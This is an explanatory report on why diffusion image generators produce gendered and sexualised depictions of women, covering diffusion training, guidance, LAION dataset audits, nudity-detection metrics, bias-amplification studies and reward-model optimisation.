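# Why fine-tuned image generators inherit gendered and sexualised defaults, and how well attempts to remove them work

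## How a text-to-image model fills in what the prompt leaves out

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-known open ones, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. A prompt specifies very little of what the picture shows. For example, the prompt "a woman on a park bench" leaves out her age, her clothes, her posture and where she is looking, but the picture will show something specific for each.

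When a prompt leaves details out, the model shows women posing, youthful or half-dressed more often than the wording gives reason to expect. A sexualised default is sexualised posing, dress or nudity that appears although the prompt did not ask for it. In an early test, reported in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion short, ambiguous prompts that named a country and the human body but nothing sexual. Across 50 countries, an average of 35% of the images showed explicit nudity. For Japan the share was over 75%.

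### Three parts and one training task

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numerical vectors. A denoising network uses those vectors to estimate which part of a noisy picture is noise. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which avoids computation on detail nobody can see, and an image decoder then expands the finished result into pixels.

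The prompt influences the image through a mechanism called cross-attention. At several layers of the network, each region of the emerging image produces a query and each piece of the prompt produces a key. The better a query and a key match, the more that piece of text influences that region. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a CLIP model, which was trained beforehand to match images with captions, so the vectors it produces from the prompt also carry associations from that training.

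Training consists of one exercise, repeated an enormous number of times. Take an image x₀ with its caption c, draw some random noise ε, and mix the two:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

Here t is the noise level, and α_t and σ_t set how much image and how much noise go into the mixture. The network sees x_t, t and c and has to estimate ε. Training adjusts its weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

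E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

ε is the noise that actually went in, ε_θ is the network's estimate, and θ stands for the weights. The double bars with the square add up the squared errors over the whole picture, and E means the average over images, captions, noise draws and noise levels. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this simple form, without captions, by dropping the weighting factors from a more complicated formula. That puts more emphasis on heavily noised pictures, where the task is harder. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use a different kind of network and a different prediction target. The underlying idea carries over, though: Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive the main formulations from one another.

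### Why the gaps fill from the data

The network cannot recover the noise because many different clean pictures, each combined with different noise, could have produced the same noisy picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that nothing in a single noisy picture distinguishes these possibilities. Training uses squared error, and predicting the average minimises that error, so the ideal network outputs the average noise over all the training images that could have produced x_t, given the caption.

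That average turns out to hold what a generator needs. A standard result, Tweedie's formula, makes it equal to

−σ_t ∇ log p_t(x_t | c)

where p_t(x_t | c) is the probability of a noisy picture among noised training images with caption c. The gradient ∇ log p_t, known as the score, points towards pictures that are more common for that caption. Subtracting the estimated noise therefore moves the picture in that direction. Lai and colleagues prove that a perfect minimiser of the training objective matches the true reverse of each noising step. Run enough small steps from pure noise and the result is a random draw from the training images' own distribution for that caption.

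A made-up example shows what this does to an open detail. Suppose that 60% of the training images for some caption show a woman posing for the camera, and 40% show her busy with something. The caption mentions neither. The distribution is then a mixture:

p(x | c) = 0.6 p(x | posing, c) + 0.4 p(x | busy, c)

Suppose 60% of the training pictures that match a prompt for a woman show her posing and 40% don't. The score for that prompt is a weighted average of the scores for the two groups, and each weight is the probability that the current noisy picture belongs to that group. The picture starts as pure noise, which gives no clue about the group, so the weights start at 0.6 and 0.4. Chance features of the noise then make one group more likely, its weight grows, and the finished picture belongs to one group or the other. Over many random starting points, called seeds, about 60% of the women pose.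 The training loss doesn't separate what the caption describes from what tends to accompany it in the data.

This argument is idealised. Few captions occur often enough to have a distribution of their own, so a real network blends what it has learned from similar captions, and it never minimises its training loss perfectly. With no other influence, the model's output should roughly match the proportions in the data, but this does not establish that any particular default came from the data. Some parts of the system, including one found in almost every image generator, push the output well past those proportions.

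### Guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without a class label, such as a breed of dog, by deleting the label from a random fraction of training examples. Developers of text-to-image models do the same with captions, so that the network also learns to denoise with an empty prompt, written ∅. During generation the sampler computes both estimates and combines them (leaving x_t and t out of the notation):

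ε_θ(∅) + λ[ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅)]

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. With λ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with λ = 1 the result is the ordinary captioned estimate. Above 1, the sampler pushes the image further towards what the prompt suggests than the training data would. Schramowski and colleagues give the usual range of λ as 0 to 20.

People use high guidance values because the pictures look cleaner and fit the prompt better, but they also become less varied. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) plots this effect on toy data, where the outliers disappear and the samples cluster in the centre of the distribution.

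For details that the prompt leaves open, the consequence is easiest to see in numbers. Guidance behaves roughly as if it sampled each image x in proportion to

p(x) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^λ

so an image gains weight according to how much more common it is with the caption than in general. Say again that 60% of the pictures with some caption about a woman show her posing, and that only 30% of all pictures show anyone posing. At λ = 1 the share of posing women is 60%. At λ = 3 the formula gives 95%. If posing were just as common in general as under the caption, its share would stay at 60% whatever the value of λ. Guidance exaggerates whatever sets a caption apart, and if posing sets pictures of women apart, it comes along with the rest. The formula is only a heuristic, since Ho and Salimans stress that the learned estimates need not correspond exactly to any such reweighting, and real samplers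 add errors of their own.

### Who appears, how they appear, and what the model can draw

Public arguments about biased image generators tend to conflate three separate matters. One example prompt is "A realistic photograph of a woman working as a veterinarian", which follows the template that *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used to audit four generators.

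Most research on gender bias in image generators measures who appears in the images. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers, 32 of which dealt with gender. Of those 32, 23 looked at occupations, mostly by checking whether a prompt such as "a veterinarian" produces too few or too many women. A common remedy is to adjust the proportion of women. This doesn't help with the prompt discussed above, which already asks for a woman and gets one.

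Image generators can depict women and men differently even when the prompt specifies the person's gender. Chakraborty and colleagues show an example in which the same seed and job produce a male vet examining a dog and a female vet smiling or posing for the camera. They call this difference depiction bias and define it formally as the average, over seeds, of φ(woman's image) − φ(man's image), where φ records visual details that the prompt leaves open, such as pose, gaze, attire and held objects. Both images in a pair start from identical noise, so only the gender word can cause the difference.

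The prompts never mentioned age, yet the women looked younger than the men in 79 of 80 combinations of generator and occupation, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average. In plain portraits with no occupation, bare shoulders were about 60 percentage points more common for women than for men, but this gap disappeared when the people were shown in work clothes.

Depiction bias and sexualised defaults overlap but differ. The vet smiling at the camera in her white coat is an example of depiction bias but is hardly sexualised. A model that showed men and women undressed equally often would have a sexualised default but no depiction bias in that respect.

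Finally, removing a model's ability to produce explicit images would not change the image of the vet, because she is fully dressed and the problem is what she is doing. Stable Diffusion 2.0 offers some evidence for this. Its developers rigorously filtered sexual and nude images out of the training data, and Schramowski and colleagues found that biased nudity became less frequent but did not go away. Four years later the same model was among the generators in the POSE audit, where the women were more often idle or posing while the men worked. Conversely, a correction that puts the vet's hands on the dog would not stop the model from producing pornography when a user requests it.

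### I2P and NudeNet

Research on remedies often uses I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from Lexica, an online gallery of images made with Stable Diffusion. They searched the gallery with 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and kept the prompts behind up to 250 images for each keyword. Lexica's search compares keywords with the images, so prompts were selected by what their images looked like. The wording is mostly innocuous, and an automatic text scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Even so, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time, and 35% of the time in the sexual category.

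That makes I2P a good test of unrequested content. However, the team searched for prompts that were likely to produce it, so the 35% rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary prompts do.

NudeNet is a free program that detects body parts in images. For each body part it detects, it returns a label such as "belly exposed", a confidence score, and a box marking the location. Its maintainer describes it on the project page as the best open-source option for nudity detection. To test a remedy, researchers typically generate images from the I2P prompts, run NudeNet on them, and report how many detections remain.

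Papers differ in how they detect sexual images. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia with NudeNet, and combined it with Q16, a broader classifier for offensive images that tends to flag too many. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, used NudeNet alone, added breasts and buttocks, and counted any detection with a confidence above 0.2. On the sexual prompts, this flagged 24.74% of images from unmodified Stable Diffusion. *SHIFT* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet and armpits. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8, because NudeNet raises so many false alarms at lower thresholds. Percentages from different papers are therefore not comparable, and only the before-and-after difference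 within one paper is very informative.

Even a careful count of "nudity" may include much milder content. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down NudeNet's 1,042 "nudity" detections for an unmodified image generator on I2P: 485 were armpits and 195 were bellies, against 283 female breasts and three genitals. NudeNet also flags images by mistake, and *VisualErase* (2026) lists male torsos, censor-style blur, armour and fully covered people among the triggers. In two batches of test images, NudeNet alone put the rate of nudity at 19.5% and 30.5%, while a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none in either. A worse problem for measuring sexualised defaults is that NudeNet misses sexualised poses. It has no label for a pose, so an image of a clothed woman arching her back for the camera can score zero.

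### From dataset to user

Stable Diffusion also shows how a model can inherit a default from its training data, which came from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images scraped from the web. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the developers trained first on 2.32 billion pairs with English captions, then on smaller subsets chosen for high resolution and for scores on an automatic measure of aesthetic appeal. LAION's creators had labelled images that were probably inappropriate but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers kept them too. LAION's creators had advised against deploying models trained on the collection without careful investigation.

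The first large training run is called pre-training, and it produces a general-purpose model called the base model. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, run it and modify it. Hobbyists and companies modify it mostly by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, perhaps a few dozen drawings in one style. They can share the result as a checkpoint, a complete model that generates images by itself, or as an adapter (usually of a type called LoRA), a small file of weight changes that works only on top of a checkpoint. Either way, the new model starts from the base model's weights, including whatever they encode about how women look and stand.

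Safeguards outside the weights are less reliably kept when a model is reused. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, a separate classifier that withholds explicit pictures after the model has made them. Schramowski and colleagues tested the image generator that Lexica had just added to its site, using examples they knew the checker would block, and the generator returned the pictures.

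## What the training images contain and how much of the bias they explain

Outsiders can inspect the training data for Stable Diffusion, but not for most other image generators. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, published LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion image links, each with a caption. Several teams have since searched that list, or its smaller predecessor LAION-400M, for the sources of the models' behaviour.

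### From web pages to captions

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) compiled the LAION-5B list from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of about three billion web pages roughly once a month. They paired each image that had alt-text with that text. Alt-text is a short description that a website owner can attach to an image, mainly for screen readers and search engines. They acknowledge that some of it is search-engine spam or an incoherent list of keywords.

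A CLIP model then scored how well each caption matched its picture. The team dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs. The remainder was too large for anyone to check pair by pair. A pair survives if CLIP already associates those words with that sort of picture, so CLIP's own biases help determine what later models learn from. Schuhmann and colleagues also acknowledge this.

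Their NSFW classifier flagged 3% of the images, which would be about 175 million. That figure is an average over all the images, including those of umbrellas, grinders and running shoes. The share among images with captions about women matters much more for how a model draws women.

### Sexual content and the words attached to it

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined sexual content in LAION-400M, a dataset of 414 million image-text pairs. LAION had estimated that under 1% of it was NSFW. When they typed ordinary words into the dataset's search page, a great many that were even loosely related to women returned pornography, including "Latina", "Indian" and "aunty". The search page ran on CLIP, which may have contributed to these results, so they also searched the captions directly for three words and counted how often the caption or the image URL also contained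 a term from a short list of sexual words.

| Word in caption | Captions found | Share with a sexual term | Share of those that LAION had flagged NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% |

Birhane and colleagues concluded that LAION's flag was unreliable, and they may well be right, but their own word list was also crude. It included "hot" and "adult", and if the search matched parts of words, it would have counted every "photo" and "hotel". They also gave no figure for a neutral comparison word. The percentages could therefore be considerably too high, though the search results leave little doubt that these words were linked to pornography in the dataset.

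In a follow-up, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues examined only the captions, running a classifier for misogynistic and racist speech over 16 million of them. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from the English part of LAION-5B. They suggest that the larger collection's looser similarity threshold (0.28, down from 0.3) may have contributed to its slightly higher rate.

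About 6.25% of the images that LAION's classifier scored as NSFW had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But images scored as safe are so much more numerous that, if 3% of images are NSFW, more than half of the hateful captions belong to safe ones. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures, so a developer who discards only explicit images would keep them.

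In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the collection. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* put the count at 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them externally validated. LAION took its datasets offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, prepared with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group (LAION, 2024). The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, after checks against the partners' lists. Removing so few can hardly change what a model learns about women in general.

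### Counting the people

None of these audits shows whether the models' output follows the data. Testing that requires knowing who appears in the images and under which captions. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, produced those labels for nearly the whole collection, using the 376 million image-caption pairs they had managed to download in 2022.

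A detection program drew a box around each person it found. The team threw out boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which are too small to judge gender reliably, and kept 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. From these the team picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all with a unanimous label, to train and test a classifier for the full collection. The classifier was 97.2% accurate on boxes held back from training, and 95% and 90% accurate on two existing datasets. The labels reflect only how someone looks and have no category for non-binary people.

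About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. This seven-point gap helps explain why a prompt for "a person" so often produces a man, but it doesn't measure how the women look or what they are doing.

In one part of the study, the researchers used a vision-language model to describe each person, then looked for topics that were unusually common for each combination of gender and perceived ethnicity. The strongest topics included ice hockey, motor racing, ageing and management for white men, and beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers and surfing for white women. The describing model may have added stereotypes of its own, so these lists are suggestive at best.

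### How closely the models follow the data

Girrbach and colleagues next gathered 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word c that occurred in at least 100 captions, they took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated

D(c) = W(c) / [W(c) + M(c)]

where W(c) is the number of images with only women and M(c) the number with only men. This is the dataset's bias for that word. If 200 such images have "sailor" in the caption and 30 of them show women, D is 15%.

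Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were tested with prompts that each used a word for a kind of person and didn't mention gender. The target was 100 usable images per word and model, or 742,000 in total. A usable image showed exactly one person of recognisable gender. A model's bias for a word is the share of women among these images.

CLIP doesn't draw anything, so it needed a different measure. The team took a set of photos of women and a set of photos of men, and computed

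d(c) = [average similarity of c to the women − average similarity of c to the men] / standard deviation

with the standard deviation taken over all the photos. A positive d means that CLIP places the word closer to women.

For Stable Diffusion, the dataset's bias and the model's bias had a correlation of 0.80. The dataset's bias explained 64% of the variation in the model's bias for version 1.1 (R² = 0.64) and 63% for version 1.4. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the photos used, and was highest with photos from LAION-400M itself.

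R² has a precise meaning, which is narrower than it sounds:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For each word, y is the share of women the model draws, ŷ is the share that the best-fitting straight line predicts from the dataset's figures, and ȳ is the average of y over all words. Without the dataset's figures, the best guess for every word is ȳ. Guessing ŷ instead reduces the total squared error by 64%. The typical error falls by only about 40%, because the square root of the remaining 0.36 is 0.6.

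Direct co-occurrence in the data linearly explains 60–70% of the gender bias in these models, according to the study. This is a correlation, and nobody retrained a model on altered data to test it. It doesn't mean that 64% of the biased pictures come from LAION, or that rebalancing LAION would remove 64% of the problem. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is also a confounder, because OpenAI trained it on a separate, unpublished web scrape. If that scrape linked "sailor" with men as LAION does, some of the effect attributed to LAION may have come from the encoder.

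Girrbach and colleagues suggest indirect or nonlinear effects of the data, or amplification by the model, as explanations for the remaining 30 to 40%. The effect could be indirect if a word seldom occurs with pictures of women but often occurs alongside other words that do. Some nonlinearity is almost certain, because shares can't go below 0 or above 100%, as a straight line eventually would. Labelling errors and chance must also account for a little, since with 100 images per word, chance alone can easily shift a share by five percentage points.

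Part of the gap may also come from comparing the models with the wrong collection. Stable Diffusion's training images came from selected subsets of LAION-5B, whereas the labels cover LAION-400M. The paper says the two are probably similar, which is reasonable since both come from Common Crawl, but it doesn't measure how similar they are.

The study's bigger limitation for this report is that it measured gender association, not sexualisation. A woman hauling ropes and a woman posing on deck in a bikini each count as one female sailor. R² might differ for posing or undress. The team also tried to run the same analysis for ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few captions linked the words with people who weren't white.

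Gendered associations also persist in newer models. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave 3,217 gender-neutral prompts to five of these models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and analysed 2.29 million images. Women made up about 88% of the people shown looking after babies and 3% of those shown mowing lawns. The study didn't examine training data, so it can't show where the pattern comes from.

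### Earlier tests for sexualisation

Two older studies measured sexualisation, but neither traced it to particular training images. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adapted its design from psychology experiments on sexual objectification, which means treating someone as a body and disregarding her feelings and thoughts. Those experiments had found that people attribute less emotion to women in sexualised pictures, and Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP models for the same effect.

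One study tested nine CLIP models on standardised photos of ten white women, each photographed with the same expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra. The researchers compared how closely each photo matched phrases such as "angry person" with how closely it matched "person". In seven models, photos of angry women were significantly more associated with "angry person", relative to "person", when the women wore shirts. Five models showed the same effect for sadness, but there was mostly no effect for happiness. The largest effects were 1.37 standard deviations for anger and 1.61 for sadness, where 0.8 counts as large. Both came from the one model trained on LAION-400M. A captioning program that relied on CLIP also showed the bias, using words for emotions less than half as often when the women were partly clothed.

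Another test used Google Images photos of scientists, doctors and chief executives, with 20 women and 20 men for each profession. The team excluded suggestive pictures. Relative to phrases about the job, phrases about sex were more closely associated with the women's photos than with the men's. The difference was significant in eight of nine models for executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists. With so few photos, the women's and men's pictures may also have differed in other ways, such as age or expression.

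How much of this applies to Stable Diffusion is less clear than the title suggests. Version 1.4 takes its text encoder from the CLIP model ViT-L/14, and in that model none of the effects for anger and sadness was significant. The model did link female doctors and executives with sex, with effects of 1.11 and 0.68 standard deviations, but not female scientists. Stable Diffusion also uses only CLIP's text encoder, while these tests depend on both the text and image encoders.

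Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, came across sexualised output by accident while testing whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts as a typical person. They requested front-facing photos of people from 27 countries and six continents, using 136 prompts with 50 images each. The safety filter blacked out some images, especially those of women from Latin America, so the researchers ran an NSFW detector on the full set.

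The detector's average score for "sexy" was 0.26 for women and 0.04 for men. Women from Venezuela averaged 0.77, Colombia 0.73, Mexico 0.62, India 0.39, the United States 0.32, the United Kingdom 0.16 and Japan 0.13. If anything, the detector flags too few images. Wolfe and colleagues had checked it against two human raters, and it flagged fewer images than either of them.

The exact values are somewhat doubtful, though. The detector is supposed to divide a total probability of 1 among five categories, but the published averages for "sexy" and "neutral" for Colombia add up to 1.24, which is impossible if both are simple averages of those probabilities. The ranking is probably more reliable, but it may not hold for other models or other kinds of prompt. Japan ranks near the bottom here, but it stood out for nudity when Schramowski and colleagues tested an earlier version of Stable Diffusion.

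Ghosh and Caliskan consider the LAION data a likely source of this pattern, and the earlier caption counts for "Latina" and "Desi" are consistent with that. They suggest that the people who annotated images may also have influenced it. In a University of Washington article about the study, Caliskan said that such systems "not only reflect but amplify the problems in society".

### Whether models exaggerate their data

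Amplification can mean that output is more skewed than society or more skewed than the training data. The second is a claim about the model itself, and it can't be tested with R². If a model drew women 30% of the time where the data had 40%, and 10% of the time where the data had 30%, the points would lie on a straight line and R² would be 1.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the levels directly. They took 62 occupations, generated 500 images for each with each of four short prompts, and looked at up to 500 training images per occupation. Their measure was

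A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, 25% of the training images showed women but only 10% of the generated ones, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Averaged over all occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew by 12.57 points.

Most of the apparent amplification disappeared when the team matched the training captions more closely to the prompts. Of the training captions, 59.5% stated the person's gender, which people tend to do when it is unexpected. Captions identified 68% of the female mechanics as women but only 30% of the male mechanics as men. A count of all mechanics therefore includes many images captioned as female mechanics, although the prompt is only for "a mechanic". Excluding captions that stated gender reduced the apparent amplification to 8.66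 points. Using the training captions that most resembled the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and both corrections together reduced it to 4.35. When the team used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions that didn't mention gender.

Stable Diffusion seems to reproduce the part of the training data that resembles the prompt, and that part is often more stereotyped than the whole. After making both corrections, Seshadri and colleagues still found 8.72 points of amplification for one prompt, which asked for a portrait photo. They also couldn't isolate the CLIP text encoder's contribution.

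Their averages could also hide some exaggeration. Suppose the training images show women 70% of the time for one caption about a lawyer and 30% of the time for another. If guidance pushes the first to 95% and the second to 5%, the model has exaggerated the imbalance for both captions, but the average for lawyers is still 50%. The test with identical text therefore shows that the model preserves the overall balance for an occupation, but not that it preserves the balance for each caption.

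The distinction may not matter much to users, who type short prompts and get the more stereotyped result, but it matters a lot for finding the cause. None of these studies ran a matched-caption comparison for posing or nudity. If one came out the same way, the 3% of LAION-5B flagged as NSFW would be the wrong baseline, because a short prompt that names a woman's nationality and little else would draw on images with similarly short captions. Rough 2021 counts by Birhane and colleagues suggest that, for some nationalities, a large part of those images came from pornographic websites.

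## How scoring models for image quality add sexualisation

Reward models, like training images, influence what a generator's pictures look like. These programs score a picture for quality, appeal or match to the prompt, and developers use the scores at several stages of building and running a generator. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that optimising pictures for PickScore, a popular reward model, also made them more sexualised, and that this happened to women far more than to men.

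### How people's choices become a score

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues trained PickScore on users' choices in a web app (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023). A user typed a prompt, saw two generated images and clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. The training set contained 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users.

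PickScore is a CLIP model that the team fine-tuned on those comparisons. It turns the image x and the prompt c into vectors and multiplies them:

s(x, c) = T · E_image(x) · E_text(c)

E_image and E_text are the two vectors and T is a scaling constant. The predicted probability that a user picks image x₁ over image x₂ is

exp s(x₁, c) / [exp s(x₁, c) + exp s(x₂, c)]

If two images have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an image's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit users' actual choices as closely as possible. On new prompts, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people guessing another user's choice and 56.8% for random guessing.

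The app didn't record why users preferred a picture. If they tend to click on pictures with well-drawn hands, or on pictures in which a woman wears less, training raises the scores of pictures with those features. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, so many of the differences between them are details the prompt left open.

ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) also come from human comparisons, but their raters followed instructions like those in a paid study instead of choosing freely. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, ImageReward's raters scored each picture for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) explains that the developers of HPS version 2 first used ChatGPT to clean up the prompts, partly to make them less sexual. Raters then ranked pictures from ten generators.

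The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how a person would rate a picture from 1 to 10, without using the prompt. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced its training ratings to an English-language photography contest site and two groups of AI enthusiasts, one of 294 people and one of 18. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and made several design choices based on his own taste.

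### Where developers use the scores

One use of scoring models is to select training data. Stable Diffusion's developers did this with the LAION predictor, which automatically scores images for aesthetic appeal. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images scoring above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for "high quality". Captions with "woman" or "women" were over-represented above the cut-off, more than those with any other identity term they checked, while captions mentioning men were under-represented.

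That means more pictures of women, but not necessarily more sexualised ones. There is some evidence that the predictor doesn't favour nudity. When the team used it to score a collection of paintings, only 3 of 1,923 nudes reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. But the predictor may score web photos differently.

Developers also fine-tune generators to earn higher scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reviews the documentation of the 18 open-weight models on a leading leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had some form of training on human preferences, three had none, and the documentation didn't show whether the other five had.

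Developers can also use a score to choose among several outputs. Kirstain and colleagues generated many images per prompt, varying the noise and the wording, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Finally, researchers rank generators by their average score, so a model appears better if it produces the kinds of images that score highly.

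### Raising the score while the generator stays fixed

Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights alone and searches for the starting noise z with the highest-scoring picture:

z* = argmax_z R(G(z, c), c)

G(z, c) is the picture that the generator makes from noise z and prompt c, and R is its score. The search begins at random noise and takes 100 steps uphill:

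z_{k+1} = z_k + η ∇[K(z_k) + w R(G(z_k, c), c)]

Here η is the step size, w is the weight given to the score, and K is a term that keeps z similar to ordinary random noise. Because the generator's weights never change, it could already make any sexualised picture that results.

The team ran this on three generators that produce a picture in a single step: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The prompts asked for a full-body photo of a female or male person, with or without one of six ethnicities and one of 35 everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. Each prompt about a woman had an otherwise identical counterpart about a man.

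They measured two things before and after the search. One was the NSFW rate, from a classifier that labels pictures neutral, low, medium or high. Anything except neutral counted, so the rate includes pictures that are merely suggestive. The other was skin exposure, the share of the visible person that consists of bare skin below the face:

body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

PickScore produced the largest increases in the NSFW rate of all the scores tested, averaging 19 for female subjects and 7 for male subjects across the three generators. The largest rise for any pairing of score and generator was 25, with PickScore and PixArt-α, but it is unclear from the paper whether that figure covers only women or all subjects.

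The paper gives these numbers as percentages, but its formula makes them percentage points. Each picture is labelled 1 if it is NSFW and 0 if it isn't, and the measure subtracts the label before the search from the label after it. A rise of 19 therefore means 19 more NSFW pictures per 100 pictures of women, which would take a rate of 10% to 29%, not to 11.9%.

NSFW classifiers can flag images of women more readily than similar images of men, which would exaggerate the gap between them. Skin exposure is a useful check because it is measured only by counting pixels, and it rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In the example pictures, people wear less clothing and take up sexualised poses as the search goes on.

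Any search of this kind might undress people, whatever the score, because these generators may drift towards bare skin whenever something moves the noise from its starting point. To test this, the team included a baseline score called Incompression, which depends only on the amount of fine detail in the picture and was not trained on human choices or captions. If using it had undressed women as much as using PickScore did, the cause would have been the generators or the search.

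PickScore had a larger effect than the baseline, which supports attributing the effect to the score. However, the main text describes the baseline as rewarding fine detail, while the supplement describes it as penalising fine detail, and the baseline's results appear only in a chart.

Comparisons between scores also need some caution. Each score has its own scale and weight w, so the search may have optimised some more strongly than others. The comparison between women and men under PickScore doesn't have this problem. ImageReward and the LAION predictor showed gender gaps similar to PickScore's in the NSFW rate on SD-Turbo.

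The same method also changed people's apparent race. The starting noise produced, for example, a Black doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. Of the people who had not appeared white at the start, a classifier labelled 89.2% as white after optimisation with HPS and 76.1% after optimisation with ImageReward.

### What the users of Pick-a-Pic chose

The most likely explanation for PickScore's behaviour is its training data, the Pick-a-Pic dataset. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), an earlier audit by some of the same researchers, drew ten random samples of 1,000 comparisons from the dataset and examined the winning images. Some showed nude or sexualised women although the prompt hadn't requested this, including one prompt that gave only a woman's nationality and hair colour. The audit also found child sexual abuse material, and the dataset's creators took the dataset offline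 when they learned of it.

Kirstain and colleagues tried to keep NSFW content out by blocking a list of phrases and banning users who generated it, but acknowledged that some remained. A phrase list can't catch a sexualised default, which by definition appears without sexual words in the prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of Stable Diffusion XL and a model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the data used to judge new generators included the defaults of existing ones.

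The audit covered only winning images, so it doesn't show how often a nude picture beat a clothed one. Both candidates may sometimes have been nude, and users had to rank the current pair before the app showed a new image. The noise experiment partly fills this gap by showing that PickScore rises as clothing decreases.

### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues traced a milder preference of the same sort from the raters to the scores. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and then rate how attractive each face was. All the faces were presented as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs removes most of the difference in image quality, and people still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher.

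This happened whether participants were asked to rank the faces by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) or "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006), and the effect was stronger with "aesthetic preference". However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

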